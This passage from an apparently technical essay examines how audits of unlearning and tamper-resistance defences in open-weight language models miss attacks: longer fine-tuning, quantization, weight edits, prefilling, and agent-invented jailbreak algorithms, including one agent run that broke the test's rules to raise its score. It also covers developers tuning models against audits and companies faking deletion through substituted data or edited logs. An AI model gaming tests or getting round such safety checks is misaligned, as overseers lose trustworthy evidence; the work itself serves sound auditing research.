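With published weights, an attacker can also continue past the point where the auditor stopped. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Few Steps Further* by varying only the length of a fine-tuning attack. They applied six defences to four language models and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs. They measured the model at 21 points during each run, which made three passes through 9,000 harmful requests and answers.

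In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at its release. Its harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average, and the increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. For Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model reached 0.528. An auditor who stopped early could have reported a real difference between the defended and undefended models that later training erased.

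The smallest increases in harmfulness hardly count as failures of the defences. A defence called VAA kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, although before the attack it had lowered the model's accuracy on general questions from 66% to 43%. In some other runs, harmfulness rose but general ability fell, leaving the attacker with a less useful model. Each run used a single random seed, so another seed might have given a different result, as with the original tests of TAR.

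This evidence is indirect for unlearning, because the harmfulness score measures how usefully a model answers harmful requests, and most of the defences were designed to preserve refusals. A model that refuses usually still has the knowledge, so fine-tuning only has to stop the refusals. Restoring knowledge that unlearning had removed could take much longer, or require data that contains it.

In either case, as Zloczower and colleagues point out, the defender has to commit to a model before release, while the attacker chooses how long to train afterwards. Littlewood and colleagues proposed treating security as a function of effort, and an audit at one budget gives a single point on that curve. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness and general ability as training continues, next to the same curves for an undefended model.

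*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also searched over settings. It tested 21 models with published weights against nine kinds of tampering attack, using an optimisation program to try 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

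The limit on lost ability changed the results considerably. Without it, the search could choose an attack that made Qwen3-8B look harmful while its general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. Picking the highest of 40 noisy scores is unlikely to explain increases this large.

Adapting the attack to each model also mattered. One type of fine-tuning attack was the most harmful against 14 of the 21 models, so an auditor who tested only that type would have underestimated the worst case for the other seven.

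Hossain and colleagues also searched for settings of two defences that would resist a weakened fine-tuning attack, with few steps and mostly harmless data. One of the defences, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength version of the same attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every model and defence in the experiment. Like most of the defences in the other 2026 fine-tuning study, these protect refusals, so the numbers do not carry over directly to unlearned knowledge.

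An auditor can extend the sampled bound to adaptive search by counting each whole search as one draw. If the auditor ran 300 independent searches of 40 trials each against one model and all of them failed, the usual formula would give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the success rate of such searches. This would take 12,000 fine-tuning runs. An attacker who ran two of these searches independently would then have at most about a 2% chance of success. The bound would not apply to an attacker who ran one search of 80 trials, because the second 40 could build on the results of the first 40.

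## Attacks outside the tested family

Besides searching more effectively among the kinds of attack that an auditor tested, an adaptive attacker may use a kind that the auditor had no chance of drawing. The support of D is the set of attacks that the auditor could draw from D. If D consists of 50 prompt templates, its support is those templates filled in with any question from the forget set. If the auditor picks the length of a fine-tuning run at random between 100 and 1,000 steps, a run of 2,000 steps is outside the support.

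A sampled bound gives no information about an attack outside the support, however large n is. In the earlier comparison of a sealed model and a leaky one, the auditor's chance of telling them apart depended on μ, the probability that a single draw hits the leak. If the leak lies outside the support, μ is zero, and the two models produce the same record. Reweighting the results doesn't help, because the missing attack has no result to reweight.

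More sampling can find an attack that is rare under the attack distribution D, but including an attack outside D's support requires changing D.

In practice, an attack outside the tested family can be hard to distinguish from a very unlikely attack within it. A language model that writes attack prompts by random sampling may give almost every string of tokens some probability, so nearly any input attack is technically in the support, though usually with a probability far too small to matter. But no distribution over prompts, however broad, includes a change to the audited model's weights.

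### Prompts and tampering on the same models

Che and colleagues measured how much an audit limited to prompts can miss. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during each method's training. A published TAR model brought the total to 65.

The tests on each model included five input attacks and six tampering attacks. Three of the input attacks used algorithms to search for effective strings of tokens. In the fourth, a language model wrote and revised the text added to the input, and the fifth used a prompt written by hand. Two of the tampering attacks altered the model's internal activations, and one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed least important. The other three were short fine-tuning runs, one of them on ordinary Wikipedia text.

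The researchers scored the models on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 0.25. Each attack had to use the same added text or the same change to the model for every question, so it could not steer the model towards the right option one question at a time, as the prompt writer in the study by Rybak and colleagues could. The table shows the best version from each method, with a separate score for the quality of its ordinary conversation.

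| Method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
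| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Suppose an auditor had tested representation rerouting with the five input attacks alone. This method trains the model to turn its activations in an unrelated direction whenever the forbidden subject comes up. If a model knows a share q of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/4, which gives

q = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

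By this estimate, the original model knew 60% of the answers, and the unlearned model revealed 4% under the best input attack. With 1,000 questions, the 95% upper bound on its accuracy would be about 30%, which corresponds to a q of about 7%. An auditor using only input attacks would have concluded that almost nothing remained. But after the best tampering attack, q was 55%. Asking more questions would have brought the auditor's bound closer to 4%, and so further from 55%.

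For ELM, which trains the model to imitate someone ignorant of the subject, the input-only estimate is 17%. An auditor would have learned from this estimate that some knowledge remained, but tampering recovered all of it.

An input-only audit would also have ranked the methods badly. GradDiff had the lowest score after input attacks and the second-highest after tampering. RMU did worse than most under input attacks but had the second-lowest score after tampering. TAR resisted tampering best, but its model could barely hold a conversation.

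Che and colleagues also computed a standard unlearning score: the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy minus the drop in general ability, divided by the largest possible drop in accuracy. Representation rerouting and ELM scored highest, at 0.96 and 0.95 out of 1. Tampering reversed nearly all of the apparent forgetting in both.

The shortest fine-tuning attack, a single training step on 64 biology texts from the retain set, raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Some of the other fine-tuning attacks used papers from the forget set and might have taught the model the answers again, but that cannot easily explain this result. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 50 steps, while one input attack needed over 5,000 passes through the model.

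### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

The results of known attacks may help an auditor predict how well an attack that nobody has invented yet would work. Across the 65 models, the success of any two input attacks correlated at 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that resisted one usually resisted the others. By the design-effect formula, five attacks with a correlation of 0.78 give an auditor about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Tampering attacks correlated less strongly, both with input attacks and with each other.

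Principal component analysis looks for a few weighted combinations of the 11 attacks that can stand in for all of them. Three such combinations explain 89% of the variation, and the most important one mainly separated fine-tuning on biology texts from all the other attacks. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by how similarly they performed, those with similar algorithms tended to end up in the same group. The exceptions were deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which behaved much like gradient-free input attacks.

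If most attacks exploit a few shared weaknesses, an auditor who has tested for each one is somewhat less likely to be surprised by a new attack. But the five input attacks largely missed the weakness that fine-tuning exploited.

Fine-tuning also gave fairly conservative estimates of what input attacks could do. The better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology texts matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. In a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute contributed an input attack that the other researchers could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

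That record is weaker evidence than 60 successes in 65 independent trials would be, because the models are mostly repeated versions from eight methods and all derive from the same original. In a parallel experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning beat the ordinary input attacks but generally did not beat a proprietary multi-turn attack. Success on WMDP-Bio was also a poor predictor of results on a different biology test from the Institute.

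Adding tampering attacks to a statistical model raised the correlation between its predictions and the true values from 0.77 to 0.83 for the most successful input attack. It did not improve predictions for the average input attack, which other input attacks predicted best. An auditor interested in the worst prompt would therefore have reason to tamper with the weights, but one interested only in p_D for prompts would have little.

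A tampering result can greatly overstate what an attacker can do with prompts. For representation rerouting, the gap between the two was 38 percentage points. A cautious company that rejected the model because of the tampering result might reject one that no prompt could break.

### Rounding the weights

Some attacks missing from published evaluations were simple. One was quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision. People routinely do this to run large models on cheaper hardware, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that it can also reverse unlearning.

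One of their tests used a model trained on the Harry Potter novels. They unlearned the novels by training in reverse, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other text. They then gave the model the start of a passage and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its continuation matched the book.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
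| Unlearned | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model looked slightly better than the retrained one. At 4 bits, it reproduced the Harry Potter books almost as well as the original model did. Rounding the weights adds no information about the books, so the unlearned model must have retained the text. With unlearning methods that include a safeguard for general ability, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

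The explanation lies in how little unlearning changes the weights. Rounding to N bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step size

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N − 1)

where max|w| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight by 0.5. If the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the move carries it across a boundary with probability 0.5/Δ. That is 2% at 4 bits and 32% at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the original and unlearned models therefore round to nearly the same weights.

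Developers keep these changes small to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried larger changes to selected parts of the model, which lowered the 4-bit score in the Harry Potter test from 75.6 to 16.4. But the score for related knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

Later methods resist quantization better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantization one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, since it needs no special prompts and no further training. Its own method scored 0.87 on the verbatim test for the same books at 4 bits, well below the retrained model's 14. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes one way to achieve this by making the model forget across a neighbourhood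 of similar weights, so that rounding does not undo the forgetting. The problem persists for other methods, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) finds that unlearning is generally weaker at 4 bits than at 8.

Developers can evidently defend against quantization once they know to test for it. In early 2024, an auditor who sampled prompts against the full-precision model could have reported a correct bound and seen no sign that quantization would undo the unlearning. An ordinary user might then have undone it by quantizing the model to fit on a laptop.

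### Defences tested against one kind of attack

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found a similar gap when they examined TAR and SEAM, two defences meant to keep published models refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues had already weakened TAR with modified fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues used two well-known methods without any fine-tuning. One edits the weights to suppress refusals, and the other supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

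Reported success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, defence and test questions, although one defended model had actually started at 29% on one set of questions. The highest figures also reflect many attempts, because the researchers tried up to 96 versions of the weight edit on the largest model and counted a request as a success if any version worked.

A single version of the attack, chosen in advance on other requests, still raised SEAM's rate on one benchmark from 2% to 58%, but it raised TAR's only from 5% to 6%. Trying all 96 versions raised TAR's rate to 26%. The evidence against SEAM is therefore strong, while TAR was vulnerable mainly to an attacker who could try many versions, as anyone with the weights can.

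Although these defences protect refusals, the study is relevant to unlearning audits because both attack methods were already public and require the same access as fine-tuning. The evaluators who left them out accepted that attackers could change the weights but tested only one way of doing so.

### When the missing attack is out of scope

A developer might reply that such attacks were outside the audit's stated scope. A TL-15 safe does not fail its rating when someone opens it with a torch, because the rating does not cover torches. The reply is fair if the threat model excludes the access that the attack requires and real attackers also lack that access. The access attackers have depends mostly on how the developer releases the model.

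| Release | Access an attacker has | Is it fair to leave out tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, text only | Prompts and outputs | Yes, while the weights stay secure |
| Hosted, with a fine-tuning service | Prompts, outputs and training on chosen data | Not for fine-tuning, but yes for direct edits to the weights |
| Published weights | Everything | No |
| Hosted, but someone leaks the weights | Everything, after the leak | Not after the leak |

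Even in the first case, the auditor has to test the version that users receive. If the company serves a 4-bit copy, a bound for the full-precision model does not apply to it. The threat model also still includes unfamiliar prompts, and the tampering results from Che and colleagues are useful evidence about them.

A fine-tuning service can give attackers enough access to recover unlearned information. In *POPS*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that had unlearned private facts about people from text and pictures. Their attacker can query and fine-tune the model but has none of the forgotten data, and instead trains the model on examples that it generates itself. On one benchmark, this raised accuracy from 40.2% to 42.9%, compared with 43.5% before unlearning. The researchers correctly describe this as 82% recovery, but unlearning had lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points.

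The reply fails for published weights because the developer cannot control what people do with the model afterwards or withdraw it. Yet according to Che and colleagues, Meta reportedly did not include tampering attacks in its testing before it published the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks are not necessarily low when testers find none, because testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws. An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a model before its weights are published has this kind of limited access.

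Whether some attacks count against an unlearning method depends on what the developer claimed, as well as on the attacker's access. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) considers an attacker who downloads an unlearned model and connects it to tools, such as a search engine. It counts an attack as successful if the final answer reveals the forgotten fact, whether the fact came from the model or from a tool. A retrained model with the same search engine could also find the fact, so finding it through a tool is not evidence that unlearning failed to remove it from the model. Such an attack would still matter if the developer had promised that the model would never reveal the fact, however anyone deployed it.

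### How long a list of attacks stays current

A threat model that specifies the attacker's access can stay accurate for years, but a list of attacks goes out of date as people invent new ones. For example, *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) reports that test data for intrusion detection from the early 1990s became obsolete within two years, but researchers kept using it for more than a decade.

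AI agents can now shorten that interval by devising attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and a program for testing new ones. The agents wrote a new algorithm, measured how well it worked, and used the result to plan the next. In one experiment, an agent's sixth attempt outperformed the best of the published algorithms, even after a conventional optimisation program had tuned them.

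The best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 test requests against a model that screens requests for harmful content, while the best published one succeeded on about 48%. Both figures are probably a little high, because each is the best of many results on the same 40 requests. The new algorithms succeeded every time against a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The best tuned version of a published algorithm succeeded 82% of the time. The agents had developed the new algorithms on other models and for a different task, so an attacker would not need to start again for each new target.

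None of these targets was an unlearned model, and the algorithms need access to the weights. The agents also invented little that was fundamentally new. They mostly made progress by combining and tuning published ideas, and they did much worse without the library. *Claudini* treats its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do and proposes that a defence should count as robust only if it survives this kind of search. An auditor who adopts the proposal has to check the agents' work, because in one run the agent began to break the rules of the test, for example by making its attack text longer than allowed. That improved its score in development but not on new requests.

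In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for weaknesses in coding assistants. They found some that recurred across products and others that appeared only in particular settings.

The finding that agents mostly recombine old ideas could be reassuring, since an auditor who knows those ideas might anticipate new attacks. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for this view in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They extracted 16,901 techniques from 32 papers on jailbreak prompts and condensed them into about 397 basic skills, such as presenting a harmful request as academic work. They also built a dictionary of skills from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and tried to reconstruct later attacks from it. Combinations of a few earlier skills explained the later attacks well, and the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Models they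 trained on varied combinations of skills also resisted unseen attacks better.

The dictionary covers only prompts, so no one could have used it to predict that rounding the weights would restore a book. Even for prompts, an audit can test every skill an attack uses without testing the attack itself. There are about 10.3 million ways to choose three skills from 397, and an audit that tested each skill separately would leave all of them outside the support of D. An auditor could include them by drawing three skills at random for each attack, but 300 draws would cover about 0.003% of the combinations.

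## Developers who tune a model against the audit

A sampled bound can fail even for attacks drawn from D if the developer chose or adjusted the model after seeing how it performed against the sampled attacks. If none of those attacks succeed, the result partly reflects that choice or adjustment.

### Picking the checkpoint that passed

Developers usually save many versions of a model during unlearning, called checkpoints, and release the one that scores best. Suppose a developer has 200 checkpoints, attacks from D succeed against each of them 10% of the time, and each checkpoint faces 50 attacks. The probability that a particular checkpoint withstands all 50 is

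0.9^50 = 0.00515

or about 0.5%. If the outcomes for different checkpoints are independent, the probability that at least one of the 200 passes cleanly is

1 − (1 − 0.00515)^200 = 0.64

A developer who reports only that checkpoint can truthfully say that all 50 attacks failed. The usual formula then gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the attack success rate, although the true rate is 10%. This procedure produces a wrong bound 64% of the time, when a 95% bound should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

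Checkpoints from the same training run resemble one another, so the same attacks tend to succeed against many of them, which makes a lucky pass less likely. If all 200 checkpoints responded identically to every attack, the chance of a clean pass would fall back to 0.5%. But a developer who changes the model in response to each successful attack does not need a lucky pass.

If the developer fixes the list of checkpoints in advance, the auditor can correct the bound by dividing the 5% error rate by 200, the number of checkpoints. With 50 failed attacks, the bound is then 15.3%, which is above the true rate. Lowering it to 5.8% again takes 139 attacks per checkpoint, and doubling the number of checkpoints would add only about 12 more to each. Alternatively, the auditor can test the chosen checkpoint on 50 new attacks. About five would succeed, giving a bound of about 20%.

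### Reused test sets

Machine learning researchers have the same problem with holdout sets, the data they set aside to measure a model's accuracy. A confidence interval from a holdout set is valid if the model does not depend on that data. But as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, researchers usually test a model, change it based on the result, and test it again on the same data. Dividing the error rate among a fixed list of models does not cover this case, because the results determine which models come next.

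Dwork and colleagues showed how large the error can be in an experiment on random data. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%. The standard error for 10,000 records is half a percentage point, so an ordinary confidence interval would have excluded the true accuracy of 50% by a wide margin.

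They also showed that the damage depends on how much the analyst learns from the holdout set. If k bits can describe all the earlier results, those results can lead the analyst to at most 2^k different analyses. Multiplying the error rate of a single analysis by 2^k therefore gives a bound that covers them all.

The same reasoning applies to an unlearning audit. Suppose a model fails an audit of 300 secret attacks, the developer revises it, and the auditor reruns the same attacks. The revision can depend on the attacks only through the auditor's reply, so the auditor can count the versions the developer might have submitted, one for each possible reply, and divide the 5% among them. If the revised model withstands all 300 attacks, the valid bounds are as follows.

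| What the auditor told the developer after the first audit | Versions to allow for | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there was no first audit | 1 | 1.0% |
| Only that the model failed | 2 | 1.2% |
| How many attacks succeeded | 301 | 2.9% |
| Which attacks succeeded, by number | 2^300 | 50% |
| The text of the attacks | No useful limit | None |

In the last case, the developer could program the model to refuse those 300 prompts and change nothing else. If D contains millions of prompts, the true success rate would stay almost the same, but the model would pass the second audit perfectly.

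A developer who hears only "fail" after each audit learns very little and could have planned all ten versions in advance. Dividing the error rate by ten is therefore enough, and a clean tenth audit after nine failures gives a bound of 1.7% to 1.8%.

Dwork and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst works freely with the training data but can consult the holdout set only through the algorithm. If a result is about the same on both sets, the algorithm only confirms it. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. This prevented the false 63% in their experiment. An auditor could similarly let a developer practise on one set of attacks, and the auditor would report back only when results on a second, secret set differed. But the algorithm in the experiment allowed differences of about four percentage points, which is too coarse for checking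 a leak rate of 1%.

### A defence trained on sampled attacks

TAR, the defence that Qi and colleagues later overcame with new random seeds and settings, illustrates how a test can come to resemble the training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first applied an ordinary unlearning method and then trained the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The training minimises

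λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and the expectation E is over attacks sampled from a training set of attacks. In each of 750 rounds, the procedure runs sampled attacks of up to 64 steps on the model. L_TR is low if the attacked model is still very uncertain about the next token in hazardous text. The procedure then adjusts the original weights to lower that loss, and the second term penalises damage to other abilities. The two λ values set the balance between these aims.

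For biology, the training set held six attacks, which combined three arrangements of training data with two learning rates. The objective averages over only these six, so any resistance to other attacks must come from generalisation.

TAR's resistance generalised to some extent beyond the attacks used in training. Most test attacks ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000, compared with 64 in training, and four of the test attacks used biology texts that the developers had kept out of training. After the attacks, TAR's average accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 31.3%, against 25% for guessing. The other unlearning methods averaged between 57% and 60%, and the original model scored 70.5%.

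The choice of test attacks depended partly on the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues say they chose many of the attacks early on and added others after finding that they broke intermediate versions of TAR. One of the added attacks combined fine-tuning on the retain set with fine-tuning on the forget set. The developers added a 64-step version of it to the training and kept the 1,000-step version in the test.

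| Training attacks | Accuracy after the combined attack | Average accuracy after all test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the combined attack | 63.9% | 50.2% |
| With the combined attack | 24.7% | 31.3% |

The patch did more than block one attack. Only two of the 28 test attacks were of this kind, so a 39-point drop in both would lower the average by about 3 points, but the average fell by 19. But the developers could also see the results of the other 26 attacks while they worked. The 31.3% is therefore the score of a version they developed using the test results, like a classifier's accuracy on a reused holdout set.

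Adding a successful attack to the audit is good practice for improving a defence, and it makes the audit harder to pass at first. Once the developers have trained against that attack, its failure shows that the patch worked but gives little information about attacks they have not yet seen.

Two LoRA attacks largely broke TAR, which had been trained only against attacks that adjusted every weight in the model. Tamirisa and colleagues suggested that a targeted patch could fix this weakness too.

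The first version of the paper lists 28 test attacks for biology and 24 for chemistry and cybersecurity. The developers left out four attacks for the latter two subjects because those attacks needed comparable unseen texts, which they did not have. The revised version averages over up to 26 attacks. All of these lists are convenience samples, so the averages would not support a sampled bound even if the developers had never looked at the results.

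### Training against the auditor's test

A developer can also build the auditor's test into the unlearning method. In *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, Di, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat unlearning as a Stackelberg game, in which the unlearner moves first by releasing a model and the auditor responds with a membership inference attack. The auditor trains a classifier to distinguish the model's outputs on forgotten examples from its outputs on test examples the model never saw. The better the classifier separates them, the more trace the forgotten data has left.

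The unlearner minimises the model's error on the retained data plus a multiple of the auditor's success. To do this, it needs to know how the auditor's classifier would change if the model's weights changed slightly. For some classifiers, such as support vector machines, a system of equations links the best classifier to the data it was trained on. The unlearner differentiates those equations to get a gradient that shows which weight changes would make the auditor do worse.

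The simulated auditor is harder to beat than a fixed list of attacks because it trains a new classifier as the model changes. But it always chooses from the same class of classifiers and examines the same kind of output. Di and colleagues' key assumption is that if the attack cannot distinguish forgotten examples from test examples, the forgotten data no longer influences the model. They consider this reasonable for a sophisticated attack.

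The assumption is weakest for the attack used in training. The method optimised the model to make that attack fail, so a low score could mean that the influence is gone or that it has moved to where the attack's classifier does not detect it. An auditor needs a different attack, such as U-LiRA, to tell which has happened.

### Providers who pretend to unlearn

The developers discussed so far wanted their models to forget, but a company that receives a deletion request may prefer to keep the benefit of the data and avoid the cost of unlearning. The person who asked for deletion then needs evidence that does not depend on the company's honesty.

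*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes Athena, a statistical test of whether a model has unlearned a user's data. The test uses backdoors that the users plant themselves. Before uploading pictures, a user adds a secret pattern of pixels to some of them and gives those the same wrong label. A model trained on the pictures learns to give that label whenever the pattern appears. After asking for deletion, the user sends the model new pictures with the pattern and counts how often it gives the wrong label.

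Suppose the pattern works on 70% of pictures if the company kept the data and 10% if the company deleted it. A user who sends 30 pictures could accuse the company if at least ten get the wrong label. With this rule, the user would accuse an honest company about 0.05% of the time and miss a dishonest one less than once in 100,000 tests. In experiments by Sommer and colleagues, 30 queries were enough to keep both error rates below one in 1,000 when 5% of users took part and marked half their data.

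Athena's error rates depend on secrecy. Only the user knows the pattern, and the company must not be able to tell who is sending a query, or it could give the expected answers to the people checking. Users can hide their identity by sending queries through an anonymous network. Athena also tested a company that used a leading method for finding and removing backdoors. The method made the patterns less effective, but users could still detect undeleted data with high confidence.

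*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines ways around Athena and a second kind of check, in which the company hands over a log of its retraining and a verifier repeats the steps. In the first method, the company retrains without the deleted data, but whenever a deleted example would have come up, it substitutes the most similar retained example with the same label. The model therefore learns roughly what the deleted example would have taught it. The log is genuine, so the verifier finds no errors. The method also removes the secret pattern, because the company replaces each marked picture with an ordinary one that truly belongs to the label.

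The second method takes less computation. The company edits the log of the original training so that it looks like a log of retraining. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, and its two columns come from separate experiments.

| Model | Probability that Athena accepts it | Score on the deleted pictures (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing deleted | 5 × 10^−20 | 100.0 |
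| Honestly retrained | 0.998 | 83.6 |
| Retrained with substitutes | 0.997 | 82.4 to 83.8 |
| Edited log | 3 × 10^−16 | 100.0 |

The check that repeats the training steps clearly fails on the edited log. The model kept everything, yet most steps in the log would pass a verifier who allowed numerical errors of up to 0.001. Athena easily detected the edited log. The substitutes got past Athena, but in this experiment the model retained no more about the deleted pictures than an honestly retrained one. The exception was handwritten digits, where one version of the method kept noticeably more, with a score of 98.2 against 96.4. Zhang and colleagues report a larger benefit to the company when the deleted data comes unevenly from different classes. The experiments therefore show that a company can pass Athena without following the agreed procedure, but they give much weaker evidence that it can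 pass while keeping what it was asked to delete.

*Really Unlearned?* (2024) found that fine-tuning a model can also get it past existing checks. The paper proposes testing the model on examples other than those in the deletion request. The user designs pairs of examples in which training on one affects the model's answer to the other, so the test would still detect a company that patches its answers to the deleted examples.

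An outside auditor with many queries could look for subtler cheating, such as a company making only half of the required change to the weights. But Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) prove in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* that, for models whose training loss is convex, meaning that it has a single lowest point, an audit that relies only on queries cannot detect incomplete unlearning without also revealing which records the company retained. Queries that are sensitive to the missing half of the update are also sensitive to similar records still in the training data. Their experiments found the same trade-off in other models that the proof does not cover.

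### A frozen model and fresh attacks

An auditor can restore the bound for D by sampling the attacks after the model is fixed. The developer first freezes the model, including the settings that affect its answers, and deposits a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights so that nobody can swap the model later. The auditor then draws new attacks from D, using random numbers the developer cannot predict, and runs them. The developer's earlier tuning cannot have depended on these draws, so each attack succeeds with probability p_D, independently of the others, and the binomial formula applies again.

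The auditor still has to count attempts when every audit uses new attacks. If a developer submits 200 versions in turn, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and the auditor draws 50 new attacks for each, the outcomes are now exactly independent. The chance that at least one version passes with no successful attacks is therefore again 64%. To account for this, the auditor has to record every audit, including the failed ones, and divide the allowed error rate among them. If nobody knows how many audits there will be, the auditor can allow an error of 0.05/(j(j + 1)) for audit number j, because these amounts never add up to more than 5%. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is then 1.2% at the first audit and 2.5% at the tenth.

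The repaired bound still applies only to D. A developer who knows how the auditor generates attacks can train the model against thousands of attacks generated the same way. For example, role-play prompts and translated questions might each cause leaks 10% of the time, with D containing only role-play prompts. Training against role-play might lower its leak rate to 0.1% and leave the rate for translated questions at 10%. Before the training, the audit result would also have been accurate for translated questions. Afterwards, a new audit would correctly report a low rate for D, but that rate would be 100 times lower than the rate for translated questions.

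Secrecy achieves little if D is a short public list. If the auditor draws 300 times from 28 known fine-tuning attacks, the sample will almost certainly include all 28, and the developer can prepare for every one. New random seeds would add some variety, which mattered a good deal for TAR, but the methods and settings would be the same. The resulting bound would be valid for a list of attacks the developer had already trained against.

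A larger D makes this kind of preparation harder. The auditor could publish the recipe for generating attacks, such as random combinations of three jailbreak skills, and keep the draws secret. The developer could not train on millions of combinations, so a good result would at least require a defence that generalises across them. Another auditor could repeat the test with new draws. Keeping the recipe secret too would make tuning harder still, but outsiders could not judge which attacks the bound covers.

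A set of sampled attacks is no longer secret once the auditor uses it on a model that the company hosts, because the prompts appear in the company's logs. The auditor has to retire those attacks and draw new ones for the next version. This takes little work for prompts, but 300 new fine-tuning attacks require 300 training runs each time the developer changes the model.

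## Assumptions that extend a sampled bound to other attackers

A sampled bound is valid for attacks drawn from D if the auditor tests a frozen model with fresh attacks. To apply the bound to an attacker who chooses attacks differently, the auditor needs a further assumption. They could assume that the attacker's choices stay fairly close to D, or that similar attacks have similar success rates. They can also test with a stronger attacker than the one they are worried about, or search the model's activations for traces of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

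### Attackers who stay close to D

Let Q be the distribution from which the attacker draws, and p_Q the attacker's success rate. If Q never gives an attack more than M times the weight that D gives it, then

p_Q = sum over a of Q(a) · s(a) ≤ M · sum over a of D(a) · s(a) = M · p_D

A 1% bound on p_D becomes 10% for an attacker with M = 10 and an uninformative 100% for one with M = 100.

The same assumption can cover adaptive attackers. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) studies adversaries who pick a new distribution at every step after seeing all earlier results. Each distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times the uniform density, so 1/σ plays the role of M. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) uses the same setting and notes that its results also hold for any known base distribution, such as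 D.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that T adaptive choices almost always lie within a set of roughly T · M independent draws from the base distribution D, ignoring logarithmic factors. One explanation is that drawing from D and keeping attack a with probability Q(a)/(M · D(a)) imitates Q. This keeps one draw in M on average, so when M is 10, a batch of 50 draws has a 99.5% chance of yielding at least one kept attack. With the same M and a p_D of 1%, each adaptive choice has at most a 10% chance of success, and ten choices have at most a 65% chance of producing a success.

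The condition rules out an adversary that concentrates on a single worst-case input. This is reasonable when measurement errors or other noise keep the adversary from choosing its input precisely, but an attacker who finds a prompt that works can send it again.

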